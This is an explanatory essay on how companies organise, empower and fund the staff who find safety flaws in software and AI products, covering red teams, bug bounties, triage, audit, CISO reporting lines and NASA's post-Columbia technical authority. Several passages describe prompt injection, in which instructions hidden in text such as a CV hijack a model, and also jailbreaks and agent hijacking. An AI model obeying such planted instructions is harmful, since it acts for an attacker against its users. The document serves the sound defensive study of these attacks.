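# Authority and resources of staff who discover safety flaws in technology products

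## Who finds flaws, who can fix them, and what lies between

Companies that make software and AI products employ people to find flaws in them, and many also invite outsiders to help. These people rarely control the code, the budget or the release date. Their authority is the set of decisions they can make themselves, such as how severe a flaw is or whether a product may ship with it. Their resources are the time, money, tools and access available to them. Even if these people are excellent at finding flaws, a company can still sell a product full of known flaws if their reports never reach someone with both the power and the time to act on them.

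Here, a *finding* is a reported flaw in a product, with evidence that the flaw is real. *Finders* are the people who discover and report flaws. The *product team* builds the product and would have to make the fix.

### The finders

A red team attacks or provokes a system to expose its flaws. Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. It chooses its methods and builds its own tools, including PyRIT, a free program that automates attacks on AI models. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team's task is only to identify risks, while product teams have the resources to deal with them. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, compared the red team to a car's indicator light and the product team to the mechanic in a 2025 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI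 Testing and Evaluation*.

Product security engineers work closer to the code. Larger vendors often put some of them on a product security incident response team, which receives outside reports and coordinates the response between departments, according to *Coordinator*, a guide page from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a long-standing go-between for researchers and software vendors. Such a team usually controls the queue of reports and the severity ratings, while developers control the code.

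AI safety and alignment staff study whether a model behaves as its developers intend and what harm it could do. They typically control their own tests and experiments, and sometimes a filter or part of the training data. Other people usually decide when to train the next model and when to launch it. Trust and safety staff deal with users who abuse a product, for instance to run scams or harass others. They can typically take down content and suspend accounts, but the product team controls the design of features. If a feature's design makes abuse easy, trust and safety staff may have to keep acting against individual accounts while the flaw remains.

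Outside researchers have no say over a company's priorities. They control the evidence and, to some extent, when to publish, though a company that pays rewards for reports (a *bug bounty*) can set terms for publication. OpenAI's 2024 security bounty rules required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company's security team authorised release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. Researchers also often work on their own time. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes advice for finders who cannot spare the effort to follow a report through to the end.

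People have recently begun using AI systems to look for flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, lists analysis by AI agents among its methods. An AI system has no standing to press for a fix, so whoever runs it has to do that, and product teams may struggle to handle the number of flaws it finds.

### From report to verified fix

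A finding has to pass through six steps before the flaw is gone. At each step, somebody needs a *decision right*, the recognised power to settle a question. For example, a red-teamer has a decision right over a flaw's severity if only the red team can change the rating, whereas being able to argue that the flaw is critical is only influence.

| Step | Question to settle | Who usually settles it | Resource the step needs |
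|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Whether to report, and to whom | The finder | Time to reproduce the flaw and write it up; a channel that somebody reads |
| Triage | Whether the report is real, and how serious | Security or safety staff | Staff hours, expertise, a system to test on |
| Assignment | Who has to deal with it | Triage staff, or a lead in the product team | An up-to-date record of who owns what |
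| Decision to fix or not | Whether the fix is worth delaying other work, and by when | The product team's management, within company policy | Room in the schedule |
| Fix | How to change the product | The developer and a reviewer | Engineering time; for a model, perhaps data and computing power as well |
| Check | Whether the flaw is really gone | Testers, security staff or the finder | The original evidence, and time to run the attack again |

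Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, publishes a procedure that shows how these rights are divided. According to its *Life of a Security Issue*, an outside report enters a restricted queue, where a "security shepherd", helped by software, reproduces the flaw, rates its severity, looks for duplicates and picks a developer. Chromium's *Security Shepherd* describes two rotations a week, each with a primary and a secondary shepherd, neither of whom has to triage at night or on holidays.

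Chromium's *You've just been assigned a security bug…* tells developers not to change a bug's severity rating. If they think it is too high, they have to make their case to the security team, which alone changes the rating. The developer writes the fix and a test that will fail if the flaw returns, and the owner of that part of the code reviews the fix. The security team then decides whether to add the fix early to the version people are already using. Otherwise, the fix waits for the normal release cycle, so a bug can be marked "Fixed" while most users still run the flawed version.

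The security team has authority at the start and end of the process, with the developer in charge in between. Policy has largely settled in advance whether a bug will be fixed. Chromium has publicly committed to time limits, and it asks developers to interrupt their other work for serious security bugs, though only during normal hours.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, leaves its engineers somewhat more room. Under Mozilla's *Security Bug Life Cycle*, they may lower the priority of a serious bug after consulting their manager and the security team. The default is top priority unless someone explains why users should stay at severe risk, which puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to wait. (Severity and priority are different things. Severity measures how much harm a flaw can do, priority how soon someone will work on it, and a finder who has won the argument about severity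 may still have lost the one about priority.)

The last step, confirming that the fix works, is the easiest to leave unassigned, because the developer who made the fix has good reason to think it works. Mozilla assigns this check to its quality assurance staff, while CERT/CC, in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, assigns it to the person who reported the flaw.

### Why the finder is seldom the fixer

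Companies separate finding flaws from fixing them partly to keep the finders independent, although combining the two jobs would be simpler. People who have built a system share the assumptions that went into it, and they also have a launch to think about. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to military war games and to intelligence units that governments set up after failures nobody had questioned in time, such as the Israeli unit Ipcha Mistabra, whose name means "the opposite side". Such a unit is of little use if it reviews its own plans and reports to itself.

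The other reason for a central team is specialisation. Ray's 2024 article for Microsoft, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, describes an AI red team that includes a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, and whose members together speak 17 languages. No single product team would have enough work for such a group. A central team can also try an attack that worked on one product on the next.

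When one team finds a flaw and another fixes it, the issue has to be handed over, often more than once. At Microsoft, according to Ray, the red team sends an issue to a measurement team, which assesses how much of a threat it is, and other groups then address it. A developer at the end of that chain has to work out again what the finder already understood. Differences in rank and vocabulary also make handovers harder. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than others on their team and had to compromise on practices they thought important. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School added that colleagues from different backgrounds seldom discuss their differences in time frame, status and jargon. Neither was discussing red teams, but a security researcher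 and a product manager reading the same report are in much the same position.

The separation also lets a company pay people to find flaws without funding the work of fixing them. CERT/CC points out that a bug bounty does not by itself create the "internal plumbing" a vendor needs to respond to the reports it receives. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies, but they write that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless somebody tracks the findings, ranks them, acts on them and verifies the result.

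Repeated testing can avoid some of the drawbacks of separating the people who find flaws from those who fix them. For its Phi-3 language models, Microsoft ran what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, which alternate red-teaming and mitigation over several rounds. The red team stays independent but returns each round to check whether the last fix worked or introduced a new flaw.

### Code flaws and model flaws

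The six steps come from work on ordinary software and rely on a flaw having a specific location, as it did in one of Microsoft's cases. The red team found that an AI service for processing video relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video component. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders should not reach. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. This was a *code flaw*. Anyone could reproduce it, a patch removed it, and the team that ran the service was clearly responsible for it.

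A *model flaw* is a harmful tendency in what a trained model produces. In another of the Microsoft cases, the red team tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people pictured by hand. If the secretaries came out overwhelmingly female, the flaw would be the proportion, since no single picture would be wrong and there would be no faulty line of code to correct. Before anyone could fix it, somebody would have to decide what proportion is acceptable, a policy question that a developer has no mandate to answer.

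Even with an answer, the possible remedies belong to different people:

- A filter on prompts or images usually falls to a safety or platform team, and it will also block some harmless requests.
- The product team can change the standing instructions that the application adds to each request. That is cheap, but it only shifts the odds.
- Retraining is up to whoever trains the model, possibly another company, and it can alter behaviour that nobody complained about.
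- Withdrawing the feature is a decision for the product's management, who will have to explain the loss to customers.

Each of these groups can reasonably say that another is responsible, so a model flaw often has no obvious owner even when everyone agrees it is real.

Because the flaw is statistical, triage and checking are harder too. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after a red team finds a prompt that draws out a harmful response, it still does not know how likely the prompt is to do so again, why it worked, what similar prompts would do, or whether the response counts as harm under a detailed enough policy. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, 50 tries will show a failure only about 39 per cent of the time, yet the same model will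 fail around 10,000 times in a million uses. A clean test after a fix is therefore much weaker evidence that the fix worked than it would be for the FFmpeg bug.

Prompt injection falls between the two kinds. An attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a job applicant's CV, and the model follows them. It resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the resemblance misleads people. Developers can stop SQL injection with queries that keep data and commands apart, so that the database never treats what a user typed as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore expects prompt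 injection to remain a residual risk, which designers can limit by restricting what the model can do when it reads text from strangers. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful and expect layered defences to contain most such attacks eventually, but not to eliminate them. In both accounts, much of the work falls to the people who decided what the product should be able to do, and they may not think of themselves as responsible for a security bug.

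Bug bounty rules show companies struggling with the same distinction. OpenAI's 2024 security bounty excluded model safety issues because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and sent them to a separate form. Google's AI bounty also excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) and directs people to the reporting buttons inside its products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a bounty for safety flaws, with staff moving reports between the two programmes according to "scope and ownership". The new bounty still excluded jailbreaks but accepted attacks that hijack an AI agent, provided they work at least half the time. That threshold gives triage the yes-or-no test it needs, but an attack that works one time in five would fall below it and still have about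 a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

### Ticket, backlog, archive

A company normally records an accepted finding as a *ticket*, an entry in a tracking system that describes the flaw and its status. The ticket should also list a named owner and a deadline. The *backlog* is all the accepted findings that are waiting for a fix. An *archive* is a store of findings that nobody is obliged to act on.

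A ticket enters the backlog as soon as its owner has something more urgent to do, which is normal and often right. Its move from the backlog to the archive is harder to notice, because nobody has to decide on it. The owner changes jobs and the ticket returns to a shared queue, or the deadline passes and no one asks about it. The tracking system may list the ticket as "open" throughout, even though no particular person is accountable for it anymore.

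Chromium's rules guard against this by requiring every bug of medium severity or above to have a named owner. A developer who is the wrong person for a bug should find a better owner before giving it up. One reason the project gives is that the reporter may send new information, which might go unread if the bug has no owner. Low-severity bugs have no deadline and need no owner. Chromium opens them to its own developers soon after triage and may make them public after about four weeks, in the hope that someone with the right skills will pick them up. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it means a low-severity bug can remain unfixed indefinitely without anyone breaking a rule.

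Reports of model flaws can carry much less assurance of a fix than reports of security bugs. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI promised to fix validated security bugs "in a timely manner". For model issues, it said that reports sent through the form would let researchers improve the model, but it promised nothing about any single report.

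## Where to place the staff: reporting lines and the power to decide

When a company archives an accepted finding without fixing the flaw, someone has to notice and have enough standing to object. Whether the person who found the flaw can do this depends heavily on who hired them, whose budget pays them and who can overrule them. A red-teamer whose manager also runs the product launch is in a weak position to insist on a fix, however good the evidence.

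Companies have roughly six arrangements to choose from, and large ones often use several at once.

| Arrangement | Who usually hires and pays | Who can overrule the finders | What speaks for it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory team, which has to persuade | A research, policy or ethics department | Any product manager | Cheap to start; free to raise awkward questions | Depends on goodwill |
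| Central service, which reviews on request | A central security or safety department | The product team, which decides whether to ask and what to do with the answer | Rare skills serve many products | Teams ask late, or never |
| Specialists embedded in product teams | The product team, sometimes jointly with a central one | The product manager | Early news of plans; access to systems | Specialists adopt the team's assumptions and deadlines |
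| Second line: a department that sets rules and checks compliance | A risk, compliance or security department outside the product | Senior management, by granting an exception | Needs no invitation | Rules shrink to a checklist |
| Internal audit | The board or its audit committee | The board | Can examine senior managers | Arrives late; may lack technical skill |
| Authority independent of the product schedule | The top of the organisation, from a separate budget | The head of the organisation | Keeps technical requirements away from people with a deadline | Loses staff, money or support from the top |

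A product manager can overrule an advisory team by not replying to it. Overruling a second-line team normally requires someone senior to approve an exception, which leaves a record of who did so.

### Advisers and reviewers on request

Much of what researchers know about the weaker arrangements comes from interviews with AI ethics staff, whose job is to find harms such as bias in a company's AI products and get product teams to deal with them. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, in late 2019, when the job was new. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and eleven did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs. In several cases the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were due to be released. Organisations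 mostly acted under pressure from the press or the law, so some staff brought imaginary headlines into meetings and asked what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found more people in paid ethics roles but not much more authority for them. Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff but did not have to follow their advice. Ali and colleagues call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for each change themselves. The evidence about life inside the companies comes from interviews with 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Ali and colleagues also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars, all of them public.

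Product launches were a large part of the problem. Product managers controlled the money and the time, and senior leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams often called in the ethics staff after a model was already trained, when any substantial change would delay the launch. One interviewee remembered pressure to get the product out, but no hostility.

Metrics made it harder to win support for a change. Companies judged teams on a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, which did not reflect harms that had not happened yet. A doctoral student who interned at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there. Even willing engineers asked what score would count as fair, 80 per cent or 85, and often nobody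 had a clear answer.

Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships that the ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months. A team that works by persuasion probably suffers more from a reorganisation than one with formal powers, because it has no rules that could stay in force after a supportive manager leaves.

Advisers also have no power over product teams that never consult them. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team, since each product team had its own standards and such problems rarely came up. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal,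 but product managers are the people an advisory team has to persuade.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on 26 interviews at eight US companies between February and July 2023. At the more mature companies, reviews that began as optional had become a required part of a release. Elsewhere, staff still had to look for work. One interviewee's team had its own product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find teams that would cooperate. Those teams often had a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare, but they may well not have had the riskiest products.

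Even with formal procedures, the staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over what happened next. At a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist who joined a major launch learned that the product would ship in three months and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Yet the same scientist thought that product managers should make the final decision, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. This argument is fair when the product team bears the consequences of a bad decision. Often users bear them instead, and a team that is accountable for its launch date has less reason to consider the harm to users.

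Some staff relied on the legal department's authority. One told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer calls a change a legal requirement, that will outweigh any amount of executive disagreement. This works, but it favours problems that regulators already care about. A product manager working on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work approved if the issue carried no near- or medium-term legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product.

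These studies describe 2019 to 2023, and conditions have since improved, though unevenly. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that from 2023 onwards companies increasingly created specialist roles and procedures for work that individual advocates used to improvise. Good documentation of model performance now counts towards some staff's performance targets. Practitioners still report inconsistent support from their organisations and too little training. Most of the studies (106) relied on interviews, and the review found only two controlled experiments. Interviews about how staff experience an arrangement cannot show whether the same staff would get more flaws fixed in a different part of the company.

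### Red-teamers under pressure to lose

Only nine of the studies in that review included participants from Asia. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) helps fill that gap with interviews of 17 practitioners in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with people who did. Eight were internal red-teamers or engineers who did red teaming as a second job. The others were five university researchers, two outsourced testers, a product manager and an outside risk expert.

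Testing usually came late. Eleven participants described red teaming that started after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. At that stage a serious finding means expensive rework, and managers did not always want one. An outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders (the *blue team*) win because this would avoid a lot of trouble later.

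Another outsourced tester worked on weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors linked to the AI system and generated fake news of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the fake news might help with social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. According to the tester, the system had a flaw in its architecture that the defenders had no means to fix.

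Both accounts come from outside contractors, so the people applying the pressure may have been thinking about the next contract. A company that hires an outside red team can reduce this risk by having someone other than the product team choose and pay the contractor and receive the report.

Low rank made it even harder for staff to insist on a finding. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted entirely of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a flaw in the architecture has to tell experienced engineers that the design is wrong, and some of those engineers may decide whether to hire the intern. The work had low status and could be distressing. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, and one participant described managers gradually moving the review of AI-generated pornography from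 men to women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

Some of the testing could hardly have found anything serious. A red-teamer at a large social media platform worked in a team of four. Each member monitored a separate set of keywords, and the team's discussions did not go beyond those words. The outside risk expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Ren and colleagues call this organisational mediocrity, where an organisation removes only the worst harms to stay out of trouble with regulators. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it would avoid being the least compliant in AI safety but would aim to be the second least.

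All of this comes from a small sample in one country. Several participants were academics or interns, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. The study had 17 participants, but the eleven and four who described the timing of tests add up to 15, as does the breakdown by employer, possibly because some totals omit two early interviews. The study shows that some red-teamers are under pressure to lose, but not how common this is. The late start is not unique to China, since Ali's and Ahlawat's American interviewees also complained of it.

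### The second line and internal audit

A team that product managers can ignore or pressure needs support from outside the product's management. Banks and other regulated companies often provide it by dividing responsibility for risk among *three lines of defence*. The first line builds and runs the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line, made up of risk, compliance and often security staff, advises the first line, sets rules for it and checks that it follows them. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs. Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

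A red team belongs to the first line if a product manager hires it to test a release, and to the second if it tests every product against company rules and nobody on the product team can change its ratings. Chromium's security team has one of these second-line powers, because developers may dispute a severity rating but not change it.

The second line can step in without being invited, which solves the main problem of the advisory team. Its weakness is that people start following the rules without remembering their purpose, as with the keyword lists in China. Some of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed expected little from a checklist by itself, but still thought it useful because a worrying answer could bring in an expert reviewer, who would then talk to the product team properly.

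AI companies have adopted parts of this structure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI companies' published safety policies and gave Anthropic 44 per cent for decision-making. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included reducing catastrophic risk and making judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. The assessors gave half marks for risk owners because the policy did not make clear whether this officer owned all AI-related risks. They gave zero for a management-level risk committee because they found no mention of one, so a committee that existed but did not appear in the policy would also have scored zero.

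Internal auditors examine whether the company's way of dealing with flaws works, rather than looking for flaws in the product. For example, an auditor might take thirty findings that a product team closed last year and check how many were retested. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies need such auditors because dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably and go undetected, and because the companies do not seem to follow best practice in managing risk. He also acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on auditors being able to recognise ineffective practices.

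*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses the practical choices in setting up audits. The quality of an audit depends on how much technical information the auditors can see. Outside auditors may be more independent, but giving them access creates a security risk. Frequent audits keep up with changing models but disrupt more work.

Auditors can still be right and have no effect. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented. Reporting to the board puts an auditor's findings before people who can order changes, but they still have to give the order.

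### Whom heads of security report to

Security departments are older than AI safety teams, and researchers regularly survey their reporting lines. The head of security is often called the chief information security officer, or CISO. IANS Research and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 662 CISOs for their 2026 benchmark report and found that 64 per cent reported to an IT executive, such as the chief information officer or chief technology officer, according to MSSP Alert. Only 11 per cent reported to the chief executive, and about 5 per cent each to the finance chief, the chief risk officer and the legal counsel (CSO Online, 2026).

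People who want security moved out of the IT department point to a conflict of interest. Fortune (2024) reported the view that answering to the chief information officer creates "unhealthy tension", because the CISO has to govern technology across the whole company while the chief information officer may oversee only internal IT. When the flaw is in a product, reporting to a technology chief can be a bigger problem, because that boss may also be responsible for the launch date that a fix would delay. In Hitch Partners' *2026 Global CISO Report*, 30 to 32 per cent of CISOs reported to the chief technology officer or to engineering.

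Others think the debate focuses too much on the organisation chart. An opinion article reposted on longform.social argues that no reporting line suits every company, and that the chief information officer is often the most natural boss for a CISO. According to Hunt Scanlon's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*, the IANS survey found that "dotted lines", secondary reporting lines to someone other than the direct boss, often matter at least as much as the direct line. CISOs also commonly have access to the board, but this may have little effect. Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of CISOs regularly updated their boards, but the boards mainly listened.

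The survey results differ widely, probably in part because the surveys covered different kinds of company. Splunk, a software vendor, found that 34 per cent of CISOs in financial services and 84 per cent in healthcare reported to the chief executive, far above the 11 per cent in the IANS survey.

None of these figures shows whether reporting to a different boss leads to fewer open flaws. Simply comparing companies would not settle it either, because a company that takes security seriously is probably more likely both to fix its flaws and to give its head of security a senior post. A senior post does not guarantee enough resources, and TechTarget's *Majority of CISOs now hold executive level titles IANS reports* adds that 52 per cent of CISOs considered their responsibilities unmanageable with the resources they had. Someone judging a particular company would learn more by asking what happens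 when the heads of security and engineering disagree about a deadline, and who won the last few such disputes.

### The independent authority after *Columbia*

NASA has tried a stronger arrangement. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The investigators blamed the organisation as well as the hardware. Warwick wrote in FlightGlobal that they found a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule took priority over safety.

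The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. A *waiver* is permission to go ahead without meeting a requirement, much like a company's decision to ship a product with a known flaw. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under the recommendation, the shuttle programme would no longer be able to grant itself waivers.

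The list of powers that Spaceflight Now published went well beyond waivers. The authority would own the systems for reporting hazards, verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly. The last power matters because a programme under time pressure could otherwise classify a problem as normal and never need a waiver for it.

NASA headquarters was to fund the authority directly, and the authority was to have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had found an earlier example of why separate funding mattered. In the early 1960s, the human spaceflight programme funded NASA's Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts, and for the next few years contractors and project offices ran what safety oversight there was.

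NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority in the office of its Chief Engineer. According to SpaceRef, the task group that reviewed NASA's preparations for flying again judged that this met the intent of the recommendation because it took technical requirements out of the shuttle programme managers' direct control. NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center to do its own tests and analysis. Without independent tests and analysis, the authority would have had to rely on the programme's reports for evidence.

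More than twenty years later, technical authority was still among NASA's biggest challenges, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's report for 2025, which NASA announced in February 2026. Congress established the panel in 1968 after the Apollo 1 fire. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists the panel's conditions for such an authority, which include independence from cost and schedule pressure, adequate resources, and lasting commitment from leaders. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, budget cuts were about to reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960. Staff cuts can weaken a technical authority even if its formal powers stay the same, because it may lose the engineers who know when to use them.

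Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had thruster problems on its crewed test flight, and its two astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. NASA investigators blamed leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns as well as faulty hardware, and found leadership "overly risk-tolerant" (Michigan Public, 2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, admitted in a statement carried by Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released* that the agency had let its wish for two companies that could carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions.

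The *Columbia* board wanted to keep this kind of pressure away from technical decisions. But its design mainly protected engineers from the managers of one programme, and a second spacecraft was a goal of the whole agency. An authority that reports to the top of an organisation has much less protection from pressure that comes from there. An AI company that depends on a single product would have the same difficulty, since the chief executive may care about the launch date as much as the product manager does.

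### Does independence cost access?

The usual objection to separate teams is that they lose touch with the product, and good evidence supports it. Sixteen of the 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said they had to build relationships with product teams, partly to learn what those teams were planning. Some release dates were secret even from the staff who were supposed to review the release. In one case, the product team gave the ethics staff no test connection that behaved like the real product, so the staff could audit it properly only by writing scripts that scraped its output.

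Moving the specialists into the product team gives them more information, but they may also pick up the team's habits. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) draws on interviews with 25 AI practitioners at one large technology company, some on product teams and others on central teams. Both groups mostly followed their own team's policies and practices in their everyday work, and used company-wide processes mainly around launches and compliance reviews. An embedded specialist may therefore work by the product team's rules for most of the year.

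Ren and colleagues found signs that closeness to developers also narrows what testers look for. One participant said that red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to search for flaws along the same lines as its developers, run into the defences already in place and become less creative. The outside risk expert described a manager who told red-teamers to use their imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. The manager expected the testers to trust those fixes without checking them, which weakens a test.

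The evidence for lost access is stronger than the evidence for narrowing, because it comes from many people at several companies who described their own work. The evidence for narrowing comes mainly from one participant, the university researcher who spoke of creativity. Narrowing is still plausible, since people who have helped to design a defence find it hard to imagine how it fails.

A company can give a separate red team the same test systems, documents and release calendar as the developers and still keep it independent by having someone outside the product team decide its pay and settle disputes over its ratings. It can also bring the red team in early. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when the design can still change and a finding causes less resentment. Microsoft's break-fix cycles show that a central team can test a product repeatedly without joining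 the product team.

People new to a product can help keep testers' focus from narrowing. Ren and colleagues suggest involving members of the public, who may think of attacks that insiders would not, and a company can also rotate its testers between products. According to NASA's 2004 plan for applying the lessons of *Columbia* to the International Space Station, the agency's Engineering and Safety Center drew on specialists from across the country, so it could bring in expertise without relying only on the engineers whose work it was checking.

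If a product needs a specialist every day, the company can embed one in the product team who still reports to a manager in the central security or safety team. That manager should write the specialist's appraisal and hear about disputed findings directly. This arrangement won't protect the specialist much if the product manager can end the posting whenever the findings become inconvenient.

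## Paying for finding and for fixing

A red-teamer with a secure job and direct access to the head of security still needs developers who have time to fix what the red team finds. The money for the developers' time usually comes from a different budget than the red-teamer's salary. Safety work draws on at least four budgets.

| Budget | What it pays for | Who usually controls it | What happens when it is too small |
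|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Red-teamers and safety staff, outside testers, bug bounties | The head of security or safety | Flaws stay unknown until users or attackers come across them |
| Testing | Computing power, test systems, access to unreleased models | Whoever runs the infrastructure or trains the models | Finders try a few cases and miss rare failures |
| Fixing | Time of developers, reviewers and release staff; for a model, also data and training runs | The product team | Accepted findings wait |
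| Delay | Sales and market position lost while a launch waits | Senior management | The product ships with flaws that its developers could have fixed |

The budget for finding flaws is the easiest to raise and to announce, because a company can hire ten red-teamers without changing anyone else's plans. The budget for fixing them is mostly hidden in developers' salaries. Companies seldom budget for delay, so it appears only as a missed target for the manager who agreed to it.

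Suppose a red team produces 200 valid findings a year and the product teams have time to fix 120. The company doubles the red team, and the findings rise to 400. The product teams still fix 120, or fewer if they now spend more time reading reports, so the share of findings they fix falls from 60 per cent to 30 or less. The extra red-teamers still have some value, because developers can pick more serious findings to fix.

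AI has widened this gap by making flaws much cheaper to find. Sean Atkinson, head of security at the non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes this effect in his essay *Security Stagflation*. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, seven automated systems searched more than 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, plus 18 real ones, at an average of about $152 per completed task. They produced patches for 11 of the 18 real flaws. Eighteen flaws is a small sample, but the contest rewarded patching as well as finding, so an ordinary company would probably patch a smaller share.

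Atkinson also points out that after writing a patch, engineers still have to check that it works and breaks nothing else, schedule a release, and confirm that users have installed it. He cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which the median organisation faced roughly 50 per cent more critical flaws than the year before, and the average time to resolve one fully rose from 32 days to 43.

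Paying outsiders to find flaws can have the same result. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software through its Internet Bug Bounty. It paused new submissions as reports came in faster than the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, could fix the flaws.

There is a good argument that the budget for fixing flaws does not need to grow as fast as the number found. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, compared the flaws disclosed in 2026 with evidence about which ones attackers use or are likely to use. Only about 7 per cent fell into either group, and the number that urgently needed patching had barely changed. FIRST concluded that teams that sort flaws this way should not have to hire in proportion to the total. Atkinson largely agrees, and thinks the scarce resource is the ability to tell which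 flaws matter.

For an organisation that mainly installs other people's software, this is a reason to spend any extra money on triage. It is less reassuring for the company that wrote the software, because evidence that attackers are using a flaw often comes after they have harmed someone, and one flaw in a popular product can affect every customer. Most model flaws, such as a tendency to give bad medical advice, also have no comparable record, so someone has to judge them case by case.

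### Computing power, and a pledge of 20 per cent

Access and computing power limit what finders can learn, no matter how many of them a company employs. Even staff with full access to an AI model need to run a great many tests to find a rare failure.

If the failure rate is *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. That is about 300 tries at a rate of 1 per cent and about 3,000 at 0.1 per cent. The tester has to repeat this for each kind of prompt and after every attempted fix. Three thousand short answers cost little, but 3,000 runs of an AI agent that works for hours on each task can cost a great deal.

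Research on how to make models safer needs still more computing power, because researchers often have to train models to see whether a method works. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for this research, called Superalignment and led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to that date.

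The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. The sources' account is consistent with Leike's statement.

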